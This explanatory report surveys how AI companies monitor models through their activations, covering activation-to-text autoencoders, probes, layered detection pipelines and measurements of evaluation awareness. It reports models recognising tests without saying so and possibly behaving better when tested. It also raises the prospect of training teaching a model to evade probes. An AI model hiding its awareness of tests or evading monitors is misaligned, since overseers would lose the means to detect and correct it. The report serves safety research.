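AI companies already monitor their models' activations, mainly to catch misbehavior in particular conversations. Anthropic's interpretability team said in December 2026 that it was focusing more on safety work likely to have an effect immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the company needs to catch misaligned behavior as it happens, during both training and deployment, and to anticipate how training will shape a model's alignment. Reading a model's written reasoning may become less useful for this, because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier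 Claude models at solving problems without writing out its steps. Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but the team doesn't yet consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool of this kind. One language model describes an activation in words, and another rebuilds the activation from that description. The two are trained together to make the rebuilt activation as accurate as possible. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release, the descriptions revealed cases where the model took a conversation to be a test but didn't say so. In a game-trained model, such descriptions could point to traits that nobody had thought to build a direction for.

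Anthropic also reports some internal measurements in its system cards, the documents it publishes about new models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes one from the card for Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed transcripts from an automated audit, and a judge scored how much the model's awareness of being tested had shaped its choices. The score was 6 or more out of 10 on 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three other Claude models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behavior. The lack of an estimate would also affect any measurement of lead time, because the behavioral alarm goes off late if a model behaves better whenever it recognizes a test.

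Activation probes are the first layer of the system OpenAI uses to monitor internal use of its models, according to the company's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). The next layers are a model that reviews activity, an investigative agent and an automated investigation, followed by a human response. The LessWrong post *rogue ai agents is surface level monitoring enough* adds that the probes inspect every token the model writes and pass on anything concerning for a closer look.

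Other probes monitor for misuse by customers. Another LessWrong post, *ai safety at the frontier paper highlights of january 2026*, describes systems from Anthropic and Google DeepMind in which a probe that uses little compute screens requests and a language model examines the suspicious ones. Anthropic's system covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and Google DeepMind's covers cyberattacks. Neither system addresses the possibility that reinforcement learning could teach a model to evade the probes.

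All these systems evaluate individual conversations or compare finished models. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published trait readings from successive checkpoints of a training run, whether or not the training involved games.
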